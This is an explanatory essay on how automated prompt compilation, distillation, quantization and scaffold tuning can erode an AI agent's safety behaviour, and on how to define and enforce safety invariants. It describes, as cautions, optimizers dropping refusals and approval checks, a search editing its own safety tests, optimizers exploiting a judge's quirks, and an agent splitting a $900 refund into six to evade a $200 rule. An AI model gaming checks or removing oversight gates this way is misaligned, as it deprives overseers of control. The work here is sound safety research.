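# Preserving Safety Behavior Through Automated Prompt, Model and Agent Optimization

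## Four automated optimization steps and how safety is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. After training, a company usually changes the system several more times before customers use it, to make it more accurate, cheaper or faster. Software now makes many of these changes automatically: it tries a variant, computes a score, keeps the variant if the score has gone up, and tries again. Each such automated procedure is an optimization step, and four kinds are common. Prompt compilation searches for the instructions and examples that make a fixed model score best on a metric. Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Scaffold tuning rewrites the code around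 the model, which many papers call a harness. This code builds prompts, calls tools, retries and combines answers.

The score that guides an optimization step rarely includes safety behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, protecting private data or asking before an irreversible action. Developers mostly add those behaviors earlier, through training and hand-written rules, and a later optimization step can remove them while its score rises. To detect this, someone has to write down a safety invariant, a safety property that must still hold after the step, and test for it.

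In a hypothetical example, an online shop for household goods runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can look up orders, change addresses and issue refunds. The agent asks for an order number and postcode before it discusses an account. It declines to explain how to make toxic gas from the cleaning products on sale, even when the customer presents the request as research for a novel. It waits for an employee's approval before issuing any refund above $200. The shop finds the agent slow and expensive, so it puts the agent through all four steps.

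### Prompt compilation

Prompt optimization changes only the text of the prompt, which consists of instructions and demonstrations (worked examples of the task), and leaves the model's weights fixed. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) treat a prompt as a template with open slots. They search for the strings that maximize the average of μ(output, label) over a set of training examples, where μ is a metric chosen by whoever runs the search. The shop sets μ to 1 when the agent resolves a past ticket correctly and to 0 otherwise.

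MIPROv2 is an optimizer in DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls. It first runs the current program on training inputs and keeps the runs that the metric marks as correct as candidate demonstrations. A model then drafts candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, those demonstrations and a random tip such as "be concise". To find a good combination of instructions and demonstrations, MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model uses the scores so far to predict which combinations will do well and choose what to try next. Each trial uses a small batch (35 examples by default). MIPROv2 periodically runs the best combinations on the whole validation set and returns the program that scores highest there.

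*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt. In each round, it picks a candidate from the pool, favoring those that score best on at least one validation example, and runs it on a few training examples. A "reflection" model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the metric, then rewrites one instruction. If the new version beats its parent on the same examples, it joins the pool and is scored on the full validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

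Both loops could weaken the shop's identity check. If the agent skipped the check and still resolved the ticket, MIPROv2 would count that run as a success and might add it to the prompt as an example to follow. GEPA, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, drops examples with a perfect score from the reflection model's batch by default, so the model doesn't see tickets on which the agent checked identity and then solved the problem. It still sees tickets on which the customer gave up when asked for a postcode, and the obvious way to fix those is to remove the question.

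The person who sets up the search can prevent this. In *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, Susnjak (2026) keeps the rules of the task in a separate input that GEPA may not edit, and notes that a metric for tool use can penalize unsafe calls. Both methods require someone to think of the rule beforehand.

### Distillation

Distillation adjusts a student model's weights to match the outputs of a fixed teacher model. At every position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability q(a) to each possible next token a, and the student assigns its own probability π(a). Training lowers the cross-entropy, −Σ q(a) log π(a). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that with a fixed teacher, this amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one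 probability distribution is from another. If a customer asks whether two cleaners are safe to mix, for example, the teacher might assign 0.9 to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes". A student that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of about 0.55. Copying the teacher exactly would give the lowest possible loss, about 0.33.

These full probabilities are the "soft targets" of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They carry more information than a single right answer, but using them requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a lot of computation. A less demanding method is ordinary fine-tuning on responses generated by the teacher, in which the student learns to predict each response token by token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes this as distillation with sampled tokens. The student trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it must continue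 from its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on text it generates itself, using the teacher's probabilities at each token.

The distillation loss is an average over particular prompts, so it doesn't measure safety when none of those prompts call for it. The objective itself doesn't conflict with safety, since a student that matched its teacher on every possible input would refuse whatever the teacher refuses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sorts the roughly 800,000 samples used to train its distilled models into mathematics, code, STEM, logic and "general". Safety has no category of its own, although the general samples could include some refusals.

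Filtering can widen the gap. For the reasoning part of that data, DeepSeek kept only correct responses, which is sensible for mathematics. If the shop likewise keeps only the transcripts in which the large model resolved a ticket, it discards every conversation in which the model declined to explain how to make toxic gas, because a refusal doesn't count as resolving a ticket. The student then has no refusals to imitate, so whether it refuses depends on its earlier training.

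### Quantization

Quantization lowers the precision of a model's weights and leaves the model's structure, the prompt and the surrounding code unchanged. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate values passed between layers. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides quantization methods into post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model with little computation, and quantization-aware training, in which the model adapts to the lower precision as it trains.

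The rounding itself is simple enough to do by hand. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, give the usual formula for a group of weights that share a scale s and an offset z, with b bits for each weight:

Q(w) = s × (clamp(round(w/s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1) − z)

Here "clamp" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. For example, if a group's weights run from −0.60 to 0.90 and each is stored in 4 bits, the possible codes are the integers from 0 to 15, the scale is 1.50/15 = 0.10, and the offset is 6. Dividing a weight of 0.37 by the scale gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, so its code is 4 + 6 = 10. When the model runs, the computer turns the code back into 0.10 × (10 − 6) = 0.40, which differs from the original weight by 0.03.

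A single rounding error hardly matters, but a layer adds up thousands of them. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), a common post-training method, therefore minimizes the error in the layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights, and X the inputs that reach the layer while the model processes a small set of calibration texts. The calibration set in the paper was 128 random passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. *AWQ* (2023) instead uses calibration data to find the weight channels that meet the largest activations and protects those channels from rounding.

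A second weight shows how the choice of calibration text can affect the result. Suppose this weight is 0.16 and its input always equals the first weight's input in the calibration texts. Together the two weights should contribute 0.53 per unit of input. Plain rounding gives 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. GPTQ lowers the second weight by 0.03 to offset the first weight's rounding error, then rounds the resulting 0.13 to 0.10, which gives a closer total of 0.50. But if a text unlike any in the calibration set activates only the second input, the correct contribution is 0.16, and GPTQ's 0.10 is further off than plain rounding's 0.20. The reconstruction error does not include this case because it is measured only on the calibration texts.

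If the calibration texts include no harmful requests, nothing in the quantizer's objective favors accuracy on them. Chen and colleagues criticize calibration on harmless data because its objective centers on utility and often neglects safety. Automating the choice of quantization method does not help unless the goal also changes. In Li and colleagues' QDA system, for example, an AI agent tries combinations of quantization methods, with the stated goal of accuracy in mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

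Rounding the weights of the shop's agent will probably most affect refusals that were already close. If a user bluntly asks how to make toxic gas, the model may assign a probability of 0.99 to a first token that begins a refusal, and small errors will not change that outcome. If the user presents the same request as part of a plot for a novel, the probabilities may be 0.52 for refusing and 0.48 for complying. A slight shift in the weights can then change the first token from refusing to complying, and the rest of the answer follows from it.

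### Scaffold tuning

Scaffold tuning changes the program around a fixed model. *Meta-Harness* (2026) defines a harness as a stateful program that wraps a language model and determines what context the model gets at each step. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the goal as maximizing the expected task score over all versions of that program. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this search, which may edit the program itself, from prompt compilation, which holds the program fixed.

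*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) presents a scaffold for a coding assistant. The scaffold caps the number of steps an agent may take and the money it may spend, retries after temporary errors, lets the agent stop and question the user, and can run commands inside an isolated container. Several of these features are safeguards, but a search with access to the whole program can change them as freely as any other code.

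The search loops resemble GEPA's. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose changes to the prompts and to the code that connects the model calls, while the model, its sampling temperature and its output format stay fixed. The program scores each new version on validation tasks and records which changes helped. *Meta-Harness* gives more of the work to a coding agent, which reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier candidates before writing the next one. *HarnessFlow* (2026) selects the candidate with the highest validation score and then runs it on separate test tasks. The separate test guards against a scaffold that merely fits the validation tasks, but it does nothing for safety because both sets of tasks use the same score.

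Such a search would soon remove the shop's approval rule for large refunds. The test environment has no employee to approve anything, so every run that stops for approval ends unfinished and counts as a failure, and deleting the check raises the success rate. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see that the check is gone. But if rounding a model's weights removes a refusal, nobody can see that from the weights, so the shop needs to test the model's behavior.

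### Measuring safety behavior

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests in a test set that the system declines. A high rate is good when the requests are harmful, but when they are harmless it is a defect called over-refusal.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the system carries out, as scored by a judge. This rate and the refusal rate on the same requests don't always add up to 100%, because some responses neither refuse nor help. A badly quantized model, for example, may have a low attack success rate only because it answers in broken sentences or wanders off the subject.

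Refusal and over-refusal have to appear side by side because a system can improve either one at the other's expense. Suppose the shop tests three versions of its agent on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions about cleaning products, with these invented results:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 4 |
| Version A | 98 | 16 |
| Version B | 80 | 1 |

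A refuses more questions of both kinds and B refuses fewer, which suggests that neither version has become better at telling the two kinds apart. The first column alone would make A look the safest, but an agent that refused every message would get a perfect score there. The second column alone would make B look the most helpful. Task metrics tend to favor versions like B, because past tickets consist almost entirely of harmless questions and each needless refusal lowers the score.

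An agent's replies aren't enough to measure its safety, because the shop's agent could write a refusal after it has already sent the refund. Testers run the agent through tasks in a simulated shop and count rule violations in the record of its actions, such as a refund above $200 without prior approval or an account lookup without a postcode. A short program can often do the counting, which makes this the hardest of the measures to dispute. Testers should also report the share of tasks completed, because an agent that never uses its tools would have no violations.

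Free text is harder to score, so evaluations often use a judge model. This is a second language model that receives the request, the response and written criteria, and returns a label. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a typical judge prompt, although it is for correctness rather than safety. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer under evaluation, writes an analysis, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". A safety judge works the same way, except that it usually has no reference answer and labels whether the response gave real help with the harmful request.

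Judges' mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose the agent carries out 20 of 1,000 harmful requests. A judge that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 980 responses will report about 47 harmful responses, or 4.7 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent. If distillation then teaches the agent to explain at length why a mixture is dangerous, the judge might wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless responses. The reported rate would rise to 6.7 percent even though the agent complies just as often as before. Using the same judge and criteria for both versions is necessary but would not reveal this error, so someone also has to check a sample of the judge's labels from each version.

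## What counts as a safety invariant

The requirement that "the new agent must be as safe as the old one" could mean at least four things. The agent might have to stay below a fixed failure rate, do about as well as the old version, handle every case the old version handled, or follow a rule that the code enforces on every run. An agent can meet three of these requirements and fail the fourth, so whoever writes a safety invariant has to choose among them.

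Let s be the system before an optimization step T, and T(s) the system after it. The violation rate C is the share of test runs in which a system breaks the stated property. For refusals, the test runs are harmful requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, any response other than a refusal counts as a violation here. Suppose the shop has improved its agent, which now refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests about cleaning products. Then C(s) is 1 percent.

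### Four readings of "preserved"

An absolute threshold caps the violation rate at τ, so that C(T(s)) ≤ τ. If the shop sets τ at 5 percent, it accepts any version that refuses at least 950 of the 1,000 requests, regardless of how many the old version refused. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) also defines a safe update by an absolute threshold, but requires the expected violation to stay within the limit whatever data someone trains the model on next. The paper notes that the starting model must already meet the limit, because the new data could be empty, and that a procedure that never changes the model trivially satisfies the definition.

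A threshold is stricter than a penalty. An optimizer that maximizes the task score minus a multiple of C will accept more violations whenever the task score rises enough to offset them. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, uses both. Harms with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, count as costs in the score. Severe harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, each get a maximum probability that no gain in usefulness can raise.

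Non-inferiority allows the new version to be worse than a reference system r by at most a margin m, so C(T(s)) ≤ C(r) + m. With the original agent as the reference and a margin of one percentage point, the shop's new version must refuse at least 980 requests. The idea comes from drug trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies it to diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. The paper defines an acceptable update as one that is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, which excludes changes that bring no benefit.

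Under the third reading, the new version must correctly handle every case on a named list that the old version handled correctly, regardless of overall rates. A case that breaks this rule is a negative flip, a term from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers. That paper defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of cases the old version got right. If the old version handled 100 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one gets 50 of those wrong, the rate is 5 percent by the older formula and 50 percent by Sheng and Lu's.

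A limit of exactly zero flips is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can answer the same request differently on a second run. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a way to make models cheaper to run, reran unchanged models with the prompts in a different order and found that the attack success rate moved by up to 2.75 points, or about 13 of 472 requests. An unchanged model can therefore appear to regress, and the shop's one-point margin is smaller than that noise. One remedy is to list only cases that the old version passes on all of several reruns, but that leaves out some of the cases most worth watching. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), citing work by Razan and Shivam, reports that the refusals that break under quantization are the ones the model held most weakly, and those are probably also the ones that change between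 reruns.

An enforced rule needs no estimate. Before the shop's refund tool runs, a few lines of code check whether the amount is over $200 and, if so, whether an employee has approved it. If the approval is missing, the call fails, whatever the model wrote. In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of agent scaffolds, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a scaffold should block actions that violate hard constraints and hold irreversible ones until a person approves them. The section on scaffolds covers how developers protect such rules during a search. But a rule covers only what its condition mentions, so an agent can pay a customer $900 as six refunds of $150 without breaking it. The shop also can't turn its refusals into a rule of this kind, because no short program can recognize every explanation of how to make toxic gas.

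### Hard cases

Suppose the shop adopts all four: a threshold of 5 percent, a margin of one point against the original agent, a list of 50 harmful requests that the original reliably refuses, and the refund check. The table shows five possible outcomes of an optimization step.

| Outcome | Threshold | Non-inferiority | Named cases | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal falls from 99% to 95%, with every loss on unlisted requests | pass | fail | pass | pass |
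| The original agent refused only 92%, and the step changes nothing | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Refusal stays at 99%, but the agent now answers eight requests that it used to refuse, one of them on the list | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The search deletes the refund check, and every test still passes | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The agent refuses every message | pass | pass | pass | pass |

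In the top row, the agent went from 10 violations to 50, which the threshold allows because 50 is the limit. Whether that's a problem depends on how the shop chose 5 percent. If that was the most harm it decided it could tolerate, it has little ground for complaint. If it picked a round number that the original agent would pass comfortably, the threshold reveals almost nothing about what the step did. An optimizer that gains task score by refusing less will tend to use whatever room the threshold leaves. The second row has the opposite fault, because an agent that is non-inferior to a bad reference can be just as bad.

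The third row follows from how the violation rate is calculated. The change in the rate equals the number of requests that flip from safe to harmful, minus the number that flip the other way, divided by the total, so eight lost refusals and eight new ones leave it unchanged. Opposite changes also cancel in real measurements. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), over-refusal pooled across models barely moved under 4-bit quantization, from 18.6 to 19.1 percent, but it rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another. A flat average doesn't suggest that few cases changed, either. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, found more negative flips when the new version's overall gain was smaller.

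Swapping eight refusals for eight others is harmless if the requests are interchangeable, but it is a serious loss if the eight lost refusals are all in Spanish or all concern the most dangerous mixture. Abbas and colleagues therefore want each limit to hold separately for every affected group. They also want testers to sort failures by severity, since quantization can reduce average accuracy only slightly and still cause rare, severe failures. This seems a better default than forbidding every flip from refusal to compliance, because it catches losses concentrated in one group or one kind of harm without rejecting a version that loses one refusal and gains a hundred.

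An agent that refuses everything passes all four tests, whatever the choice of τ or m, because the property covers only harmful requests. The shop needs a second invariant for over-refusal, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, also measures separately. A measure of usefulness helps too, but it must not be a ratio of benefit to cost. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20 percent of requests at one cent per request with one that completes 90 percent at ten cents per request, where each completion is worth a dollar. Value divided by cost favors the nearly useless first system, 20 to 9, while value minus cost favors the second, $0.80 to $0.19 per request.

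The deleted refund check is the hardest case to notice. If the agent's prompt also mentions the approval rule and the model follows it in every test, the check looks redundant. A search that removes it saves a little time and changes no test result. But the shop loses its protection in untested runs, such as one where a customer persuades the model that a manager has already approved the refund. Image classifiers can fail in a similar way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which an updated model may still classify a test image correctly even though its robustness has regressed.

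Fu and colleagues give a related example in which a new tool definition saves tokens but weakens the limits on what the agent may do. They propose that every edit to a scaffold carry a "change contract" that lists the part being changed, the expected improvement, the invariants that must survive, the evaluation that could prove the edit wrong, and the way to undo it. For the refund check, the invariant would be that the check exists and that every route to the refund tool passes through it.

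### Drift and the choice of reference

A non-inferiority test can compare a new version with either the original system or the version just before it, and this choice matters more than the size of the margin.

Suppose the shop compares each version with its predecessor and allows a loss of one percentage point. The agent starts with a refusal rate of 99 percent. Prompt compilation may lower it to 98, distillation to 97, quantization to 96 and scaffold tuning to 95. Every comparison passes, but the violation rate has risen from 1 percent to 5. In general, if C(sₖ) ≤ C(sₖ₋₁) + m at each of n steps, the only guarantee for the final system is C(sₙ) ≤ C(s₀) + n × m.

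If the shop recompiles its prompt every week to keep up with new products, it takes 52 steps a year instead of four, and the same rule permits a loss of 52 points. An agent that refused 99 percent of harmful requests in January could refuse 47 percent by December, even though it passed the check every week. A smaller margin only slows the decline, and a margin of a tenth of a point still permits a loss of 5.2 points a year. To limit the year's loss to one point, the shop would need a weekly margin of about 0.02 points, or one extra failure in 5,200 requests, which is far below the noise in the *SafeStart* reruns.

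This is a worst case, and if the weekly changes were random, gains would offset many of the losses. But the task score favors agents that refuse less, so the changes tend toward fewer refusals.

Comparing each version with a fixed reference stops the drift. If every version must satisfy C(sₖ) ≤ C(s₀) + m, where s₀ is the original agent, the lowest permitted refusal rate is 98 percent whether the agent has changed for one step, four steps, or 52 weeks. An absolute threshold also stops drift, but only once the agent has degraded to that threshold.

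Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer repeatedly proposing updates to a diagnostic model, and tested whether each update should be compared with the last approved version or with the original model. The approval rule allowed a margin of five points on sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each was therefore within the margin of the one before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Statisticians already called this problem "bio-creep", a term from series of drug trials in which each new drug had to match only the last one. When updates were compared with the last approved version, specificity fell from 78.7 to 71.9 percent, and sensitivity fell about as far. When they were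 compared with the original model, specificity ended at 77.8 percent.

Comparing every version with the initial model has a drawback, which appeared when the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Specificity rose from 69.7 percent to 80.1 percent when each version was compared with the last approved one, but only to 74.9 percent when each was compared with the initial model, because a version could lose much of what its predecessors had gained and still beat the original. The shop's agent could likewise improve to 99.9 percent refusal and later fall to 98 percent without failing a test.

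Testing each candidate against every version approved so far avoids both problems. Under that rule, specificity ended at 78.1 percent in the deteriorating series and 79.9 percent in the alternating one. The rule also slows approval, and Feng and colleagues concede that it can't control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The shop could use a simpler rule and replace the reference only with a version that has a clearly lower violation rate, so that the reference never gets worse.

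Regulators have adopted fixed references too. Under the U.S. Code, a medical device maker can agree with the regulator on a plan of future changes. When the regulator later judges whether a device is equivalent to that one, it may compare it only with the version from before the planned changes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, exempts a model from some evaluations if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, its scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The reference must itself have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. This requirement makes it hard to justify a long chain of models by comparing each with the one before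 it.

The shop has to keep the original agent in working order so that it can serve as a fixed reference. If customers invent a new way to disguise harmful requests, the original agent's violation rate might rise from 1 percent on last year's tests to 6 percent on this month's. If a new version also scores 6 percent, comparing it with last year's figure would wrongly attribute the increase to the optimization step, so both versions have to run on the same current requests. Abbas and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or escalating to a person. This helps to find requests that need inspection, but 52 small changes between consecutive versions can add up to a large one, so the shop should also compute the share against the original agent.

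### Four premises

The hope behind all of this is that an optimizer can treat safety as a constraint, improving everything else and leaving safety where it was. The argument for that has four premises:

1. Testers can measure the safety property.
2. The optimization step can search within the limit and still find something worth having.
3. The measure keeps its meaning when a search runs against it.
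4. The result still holds for the system as deployed.

One objection to measurement is that some safety properties don't show in present behavior. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that tests certify only a snapshot of how a system acts on a finite set of inputs. For agents that modify themselves, the paper puts more weight on whether people will still be able to correct the agent later. In its small synthetic experiment, extra optimization barely changed a classifier's accuracy (91.5 percent instead of 91.7) but reduced its gain from a fixed round of correction by about 12 percent. That drop is much smaller than the spread reported for each figure, so the experiment illustrates the concern without establishing it. Ordinary invariants are still useful, since the paper agrees that a system must behave acceptably now, and the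 shop can still count unapproved refunds. But a system could keep every invariant on the list and still become less safe in a way that nobody had thought to list.

The premise about search fails if no useful candidate meets the limit. Prompt compilation can always keep the old prompt, which passes a non-inferiority test by definition. Quantization has no such fallback, because the full-precision model doesn't fit on the cheaper hardware, and there may be no 4-bit version that is safe enough. Even where good candidates exist, finding them may be impractical. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region of weights in which every point provably meets the limit. Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so they show how to compute an approximation. If the region is too small, the constraint keeps the model safe but also prevents it from improving.

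A search can also find candidates that pass the tests without behaving as the testers intended. It can exploit the quirks of a judge model, or select a candidate that passed a particular set of requests by chance. Fu and colleagues warn that with a weak verifier, the agent "will learn to optimize against the wrong signal". The problem is worse when the search can change the tests. A scaffold search with permission to edit the whole repository could raise its pass rate by editing the safety tests, and Wang and colleagues argue that a gate that an agent can loosen or delete is no longer a safety mechanism. Storing the tests where the search can't edit them solves that problem, but it doesn't prevent chance passes or fix a judge's blind spots. The third premise therefore seems to me the weakest of the four for any invariant that depends on a score.

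Even a sound result may not hold after deployment, because the tests cover one system in one setting. If the shop certifies its new prompt on the full-precision model and then quantizes the model, the certification does not cover the quantized version. The setting can also change. The approval rules of Feng and colleagues lost their guarantees in simulations where the ranking of versions shifted over time, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such guarantees assume data from an unchanging source. An enforced rule depends much less on measurement and statistics, but it relies just as much on the deployed system and setting matching those that were checked. The refund check protects the shop only while every refund goes through the code that contains it. A second team could bypass the check, without changing that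 code, by connecting the model directly to the payment system.

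## Ways to build a constraint into an optimizer

An optimizer can take a safety invariant into account while it searches, instead of leaving all the checking until afterwards. Let x be a candidate, which may be a prompt, a set of weights or a scaffold, with task score R(x) and violation rate C(x). The constrained problem is:

maximize R(x) subject to C(x) ≤ τ

A candidate is feasible if it meets every limit. A non-inferiority test can be written the same way, by setting the limit τ to the reference system's violation rate plus the margin. Each case in a list of named cases becomes its own constraint.

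Suppose the shop's prompt compiler has found two prompts. Prompt A resolves 80 percent of past tickets, with a 6 percent violation rate on harmful requests. Prompt B resolves 76 percent, with a 1.5 percent violation rate. The limit is 2 percent, so the optimizer should return B. Whether it does depends on how the shop builds the limit into the optimizer. It could use a fixed weighted score, a Pareto front, an adaptive multiplier, a hard filter or, for changes to a model's weights, projection onto a certified region.

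### A fixed weighted score

The easiest method is to subtract a penalty from the task score, giving R(x) − w × C(x), where the weight w is chosen before the search. At w = 0.5, A scores 80 − 3 = 77 and B scores 76 − 0.75 = 75.25, so the optimizer returns A even though it has three times the permitted violations. B wins only if w exceeds 4/4.5, or about 0.89, and the shop can't calculate that threshold until it has found both prompts.

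In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this is the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement, because the weight sets how the requirement trades off against other objectives, not the level it must reach. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target exactly. The nearest one overshot it and reached 74 percent accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training met the target with 84 percent accuracy. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

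Sometimes no weight selects the best feasible prompt. If the candidates also include a prompt Z that resolves 75.5 percent of tickets with no violations, B is still the best feasible choice, but it needs a weight above 0.89 to beat A and below 0.33 to beat Z. On a plot of tickets resolved against violations, B lies below the straight line from Z to A, and a point below such a line can never have the highest weighted score. Ramirez and colleagues also object to weights on grounds of accountability. Lowering a weight from 0.9 to 0.8 looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see what it means to raise a limit from 2 percent to 6 percent.

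A fixed weight works much better if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The score becomes R(x) − w × max(C(x) − τ, 0). B and Z then keep their full task scores, A drops to 80 − 4w, and any weight above 1 selects B. If task scores lie between 0 and 1 and at least one candidate is within the limit, a weight of 1/ε guarantees that the best-scoring candidate exceeds the limit by at most ε. To guarantee an excess of at most a tenth of a percentage point this way, the shop would need a weight of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues train with a moderate weight that they don't derive from the bound, so their guarantee describes an ideal optimizer better than it describes their models.

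### A Pareto front

A search can also avoid weights by keeping every prompt on the Pareto front. A prompt is on the front if no other prompt is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A, B and Z are all on the front, so this method keeps B even though no simple weighted score would select it.

But the definition of the front does not mention the limit. The compiler might find these three prompts instead:

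| Prompt | Tickets resolved | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6% |
| F | 78% | 4% |
| G | 74% | 2.5% |

Each is on the front, but none meets the 2 percent limit. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prompt optimizer that uses multipliers, gives this as the reason for not relying on Pareto selection. The front is more useful to someone who hasn't yet set the limit, because it shows how much task performance is lost for a gain in safety. Here, going from F to G lowers violations by 1.5 points and resolved tickets by four points.

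### Adaptive multipliers

A third construction changes the weight during the search. It starts from the Lagrangian, a function that combines the task score and the constraint:

L(x, λ) = R(x) − λ(C(x) − τ), with λ ≥ 0

The optimizer looks for the x that makes L large, while a separate rule adjusts the multiplier λ to make L small. After each round, the rule adds the measured excess times a step size η:

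λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(x) − τ))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the system is over its budget and can fall once it is under. With η = 5 and rates written as fractions, each round in which A wins adds 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 to the multiplier. Each round in which B wins subtracts 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. Starting from 0.5, the search goes as follows, with L in percentage points:

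| Round | λ | L for A | L for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 78.00 | 76.25 | A |
| 2 | 0.700 | 77.20 | 76.35 | A |
| 3 | 0.900 | 76.40 | 76.45 | B |
| 4 | 0.875 | 76.50 | 76.44 | A |
| 5 | 1.075 | 75.70 | 76.54 | B |

B overtakes A once λ passes 0.89, a threshold nobody had to guess. But B's violations are below the limit, so λ falls again and A wins round 4. From then on the search repeats a nine-round cycle in which A wins once and B wins eight times. The average violation rate over the cycle is exactly 2 percent, but the shop has to deploy a single prompt, and a search that stopped in round 4 would return one with a rate of 6 percent. Pandit and colleagues criticize multiplier methods in general for guaranteeing feasibility only on average over the training rounds.

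This oscillation is an old problem in constrained reinforcement learning, the field from which language-model researchers took multiplier methods. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward while keeping its total cost, such as from collisions, within a limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that multipliers oscillate and overshoot, so agents break their limits during training. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess over the limit, so they added terms for the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for such agents, confirms that these terms reduce the oscillation. On its velocity tasks, adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm reduced cost by 98 percent but also reduced reward by 45 percent.

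Damping can't fix every case. If the pool also contains Z, a multiplier that ranks prompts by L will switch between A and Z and never choose B, because at any moment L is another weighted score. Ramirez and colleagues show that when x varies continuously, a damped multiplier can settle on a solution that no fixed weight reaches. That doesn't carry over to a short list of finished prompts, which has no continuous path between A and Z.

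Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that score well on a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments, and used a multiplier to balance the two. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on their test prompts, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier wasn't the only cause, since the later rounds also added new attack prompts to the training data. A more direct comparison replaced the multiplier with fixed weights, testing seven from 0.01 to 100. The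 extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the multiplier did.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's responses. Harmless responses have negative costs, so many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every response, but relaxed it because they had no practical way to guarantee the stricter version. The cost model also makes mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that it gave an unsafe rating to a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. An optimizer under this constraint would learn to avoid the word "lockpick" as well as harmful content.

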